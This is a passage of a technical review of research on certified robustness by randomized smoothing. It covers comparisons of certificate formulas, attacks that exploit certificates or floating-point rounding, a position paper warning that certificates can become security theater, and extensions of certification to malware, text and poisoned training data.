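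They also prove a more practical result for inputs with enough dimensions. If the original noise follows a modified Gaussian distribution and the network correctly classifies essentially all noisy copies below a certain noise length, their method can certify a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a standard ImageNet input with 150,528 dimensions, this is about 7.8σ, nearly twice the 4σ that ordinary smoothing can certify with roughly 100,000 copies. In experiments with 100,000 copies, they certified consistently larger radii than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the theorem's condition does not hold for every input.

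Assumptions about the network can also rule out the worst case. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives larger radii for networks whose own outputs change slowly with the input. The improvement shrinks when the winning class has a high probability or the noise level is large.

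## What did the group's later papers find about comparing and relying on certificates?

Certified accuracy summarizes a whole test set in one number, but an attacker may care about a single input. In *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) therefore compare certificates one input at a time. Their later papers examine the value of certificates in deployed systems.

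### Comparing certificates input by input

At a given noise level, the formulas in "It's Simplex!" depend only on p0 and p1, the probabilities of an input's top two classes, so anyone can compare two formulas across every possible pair of probabilities without a network or a dataset. They can then check where the inputs of a real dataset fall. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so the votes are spread across more classes than on CIFAR-10 and both probabilities tend to be lower. More noise has the same effect. Which formula does better can therefore depend on the dataset.

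The paper's main comparison is between three formulas. The first is Cohen and colleagues' one-class radius. The second, which Bai Li and others published in 2019, uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third is new and comes from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's data went into them.

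A random procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if switching to a neighbouring input can raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most e^ε p + δ. Here, two images are neighbours if they are at most a distance L apart, and the Gaussian noise makes the procedure private. Nothing the network does to the noisy image can weaken the guarantee. The certificate follows in four steps.

1. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-privacy for images up to L apart if Φ(L/2σ − εσ/L) − e^ε Φ(−L/2σ − εσ/L) ≤ δ, where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of z.
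2. After an attacker moves the image by L, the winner's probability is therefore at least e^−ε(p0 − δ), and the runner-up's is at most e^ε p1 + δ.
3. The winner stays ahead if p0 − e^2ε p1 − (1 + e^ε)δ ≥ 0.
4. A numerical search over ε and δ finds the largest L that meets both conditions.

An earlier certificate by Mathias Lecuyer and others used the same idea with a looser version of step 1 and allowed ε only up to 1.

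Cullen and colleagues report that the new formula more than doubles the radius for some inputs. On ImageNet at σ = 1, it certifies 98% of inputs at a radius above 0.05, compared with 89% for the one-class radius. They also suggest computing all three radii and keeping the largest, which adds less than 0.1 seconds per formula. This is valid because all three radii come from the same confidence bounds on the same votes, so if the bounds hold, every radius holds. The search in "Double Bubble" needed a correction because it drew new votes at each step.

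### The missing baseline

The reported gains depend on leaving out Cohen and colleagues' two-class radius. "It's Simplex!" acknowledges that this radius is tighter but uses the one-class radius, as the original experiments did. The comparison is uneven because the other two formulas use both p0 and p1. The choice is also strange because the group had used the two-class radius in "Double Bubble".

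The table shows what each formula gives at σ = 1 for exact class probabilities.

| p0 | p1 | One-class | Bai Li and others | New formula | Two-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | none | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | none | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

With p0 = 0.6 and p1 = 0.1, the new radius is 2.8 times the one-class radius but 7% smaller than the two-class radius. The last row shows the kind of input for which the new formula more than doubles the best of the other candidates, and the two-class radius is still slightly larger. The two-class radius must be at least as large in every row, because the optimality theorem shows that no sound certificate can get a larger radius from the same two probabilities. Including it among the candidates would therefore make it unnecessary to compute the others.

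The extra 9% of inputs has a similar explanation. The one-class form cannot certify an input when p0 is below one half, however far behind the runner-up is, but the two-class form can. In its two-class form, the 2019 formula already certified 97% of inputs, so the new formula added only one percentage point.

"It's Simplex!" also reports radii up to five times larger for classifiers that average the network's scores instead of counting votes. However, the new formula cannot beat the two-class formula, which also works for these classifiers because the lemma of Salman and colleagues holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1. The paper treats the two differential privacy formulas as the only ones that apply.

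The 98% figure also includes wrong predictions. The ImageNet network at σ = 1 classified only 43% of inputs correctly, so at least 55% of all inputs received a certificate for the wrong class. At σ = 5, accuracy fell to 9%, but 91% of inputs were still certified.

The input-by-input comparison is still useful, arguably more so than the new formula. Unlike average results, it shows that the one-class radius, which many papers use, is much smaller than it could be when the votes spread over many classes.

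### Can attackers use certificates?

An attacker who knows an input's certified radius can skip everything inside it when searching for an adversarial example. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea and tested it against smoothed classifiers. It looks for small changes to the input, which are harder to detect than large ones. They report that it produced the smaller adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

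The evidence is strongest on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the new attack succeeded about as often as the standard iterative attack and its median change was 7% to 15% smaller. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the medians were 0.83 for the new attack and 0.92 for the standard one. The gap was wider on ImageNet, with medians of 1.14 and 2.05 at the same noise level, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of inputs there, compared with 82% for the standard one. The medians cover only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the hard inputs will look better than it is.

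The attack doesn't break any certificates, since every adversarial example lay outside the certified radius, as the certificate guarantees. It is also useful to defenders because it limits how much larger a certificate could be. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples were typically about 56% further away than the certified radius, so no method could enlarge a typical certificate by more than that. On ImageNet the gap was 127% or more, which leaves more room for larger certificates or better attacks.

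Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates confidential. They advise releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and σ can calculate the radius even if it is hidden. An attacker could still train a substitute model, but would need more resources to do so.

This advice is sensible, but the experiments do not measure how much it would help. The attacker in the experiments knows σ and can compute gradients through the smoothed classifier, and so could classify the noisy copies and compute the certificate even if nobody published it. The advice matters most for attackers who can only send queries to a system and read its answers.

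### When rounding breaks a guarantee

The attack in "Et Tu Certifications" leaves the mathematics of the certificate intact. But the proofs behind certificates assume exact real numbers, and computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, and that an attacker can look for adversarial examples between the correct radius and the computed one.

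They used two tests of success. In the strict test, the true length of the change had to be within the certified radius. In the looser test, only the length calculated by ordinary software had to be within the radius, and that calculation has its own rounding errors. Against simple linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images in the looser test but at most 0.16% in the strict one, so many of the changes that passed the looser test were probably just outside the true radius. For neural networks, the paper reports results only for the looser test, including success on about 16% of attacked images for one ordinary network and up to 21% for randomized smoothing.

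The errors are often tiny. In one MNIST example, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place, which makes no practical difference. But the error depends on the model and the data, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues could easily construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples more than 0.1 inside the computed radius. They fix this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value, and report the lower end of the range for the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

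In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2023), Voráček and Hein reported a more striking failure, a simple case in which the computed certificate had a radius of 1.26 but an adversarial example lay only 0.8 away. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10 and proposed a version of smoothing that remains sound under rounding and runs at essentially the same speed as the standard version.

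In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026), also at the University of Melbourne, gives the clearest answer so far to how much this should worry someone with an ordinary network. Murray studied a deterministic certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. The certifier had a machine-checked proof and used exact arithmetic, so any rounding errors came from the network. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around ordinary test images found none at the radii people use in practice.

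The result changes if an attacker controls the network's weights. Murray altered an MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% were false. So rounding is mostly a concern when certifying a model from an untrusted source. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all the false certificates found. It takes milliseconds per input and, except on CIFAR-10, certifies nearly as many correctly classified inputs as before.

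### Why a certified input may still be an attacked one

The group's 2025 position paper addresses a more basic problem that remains after the arithmetic is fixed. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, although researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In an academic test, the researcher knows the correct label and starts from a clean image. A system in use doesn't know the correct label, and the image it receives may already be an adversarial example, which can also have a certificate.

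They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. At σ = 0.5, the formula certifies every image at a radius of about 0.34. These certificates are all valid because the prediction never changes, but they don't indicate whether a prediction is right or whether anyone has tampered with the image. The ImageNet network with 43% accuracy and 98% of inputs certified is a less extreme example.

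Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates work against an attacker with a known limit, so the objection does not apply in that case. Suppose the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker cannot change any image by more than 0.5. The original image must then lie inside the certified ball, so the attack cannot have changed the prediction. In practice, nobody enforces such a limit. An attacker willing to make a change of 0.9 may reach a point far enough inside the wrong class to receive a sizeable certificate. "Et Tu Certifications" counted an attack as successful only if the adversarial example had a certificate above zero. *Certified but Fooled* (2026) examines the same weakness using attacks designed to obtain certificates for adversarial inputs.

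Attackers can also measure the size of a change differently from the certificate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the same amount produces a change whose L2 length is that amount times √3,072, or about 55.4. A certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers such changes only up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.009 per value, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. A change of 8 levels to every value, or 3% of the brightness range, has an L2 length of about 1.74 and falls far outside the certificate. A slight rotation can also move an image a long way in L2 distance while looking harmless to a person.

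### Recommendations, and the case for partial protection

The position paper warns that certificates could become "security theater", a display of safety that leads people to neglect real protection. An organisation that believes its model has a guarantee may see no need for monitoring or other defences. The authors want certificates to be one input to a wider risk assessment, alongside other automatic checks and human reviewers, with access restricted to people the operator trusts. They think the most useful signal at present may be a missing certificate, which could prompt a closer look.

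Much of their other advice is for researchers. They want papers to report running time, memory and how easily the work splits across machines, so that users can choose between smoothing, bound propagation and other methods. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, already does this under controlled conditions, but only for methods like bound propagation. They also want tests on more varied data than MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some explanation of what a radius means for each dataset, since a radius of 2 might contain no other natural image in one dataset and nearly all of them in another. They would like certificates to cover more kinds of model, and several kinds of change at once. For the software, they point to OpenDP, an open library for differential privacy whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. The rounding attacks are a good reason to check certification software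 in the same way.

A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, which no ordinary defence can be shown to do, so it can be useful even when other attacks remain possible. Cullen and colleagues concede that certificates can improve security, but they argue that the word "guarantee" encourages people to expect more than that, and that those people may then drop their other defences. They also reject the argument that certificates are still a research tool for experts, who can be expected to read the caveats, because the results will reach people who don't know the details.

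Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how people behave, and the paper has no data on that. It cites studies of how users understand differential privacy, but none of organisations that adopted certificates and then became careless. The technical half of the argument is much stronger. A certificate cannot show whether an input is clean or attacked without some limit on the attacker, however large the radius is.

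### Certificates beyond images

The group has also started to build certificates for other kinds of data and attack. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) covers malware detection. It randomly deletes bytes instead of adding Gaussian noise, and certifies 91% accuracy against any 128 insertions, deletions or substitutions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of a text, which increases the median number of certified variants by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That may mean only about five more edits, since each extra edit can multiply the number of variants by a million or so. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) certifies predictions against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen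 and colleagues, 2025) extends this to reinforcement learning from recorded data. In experiments, its method guaranteed at least half the original performance with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for earlier work.
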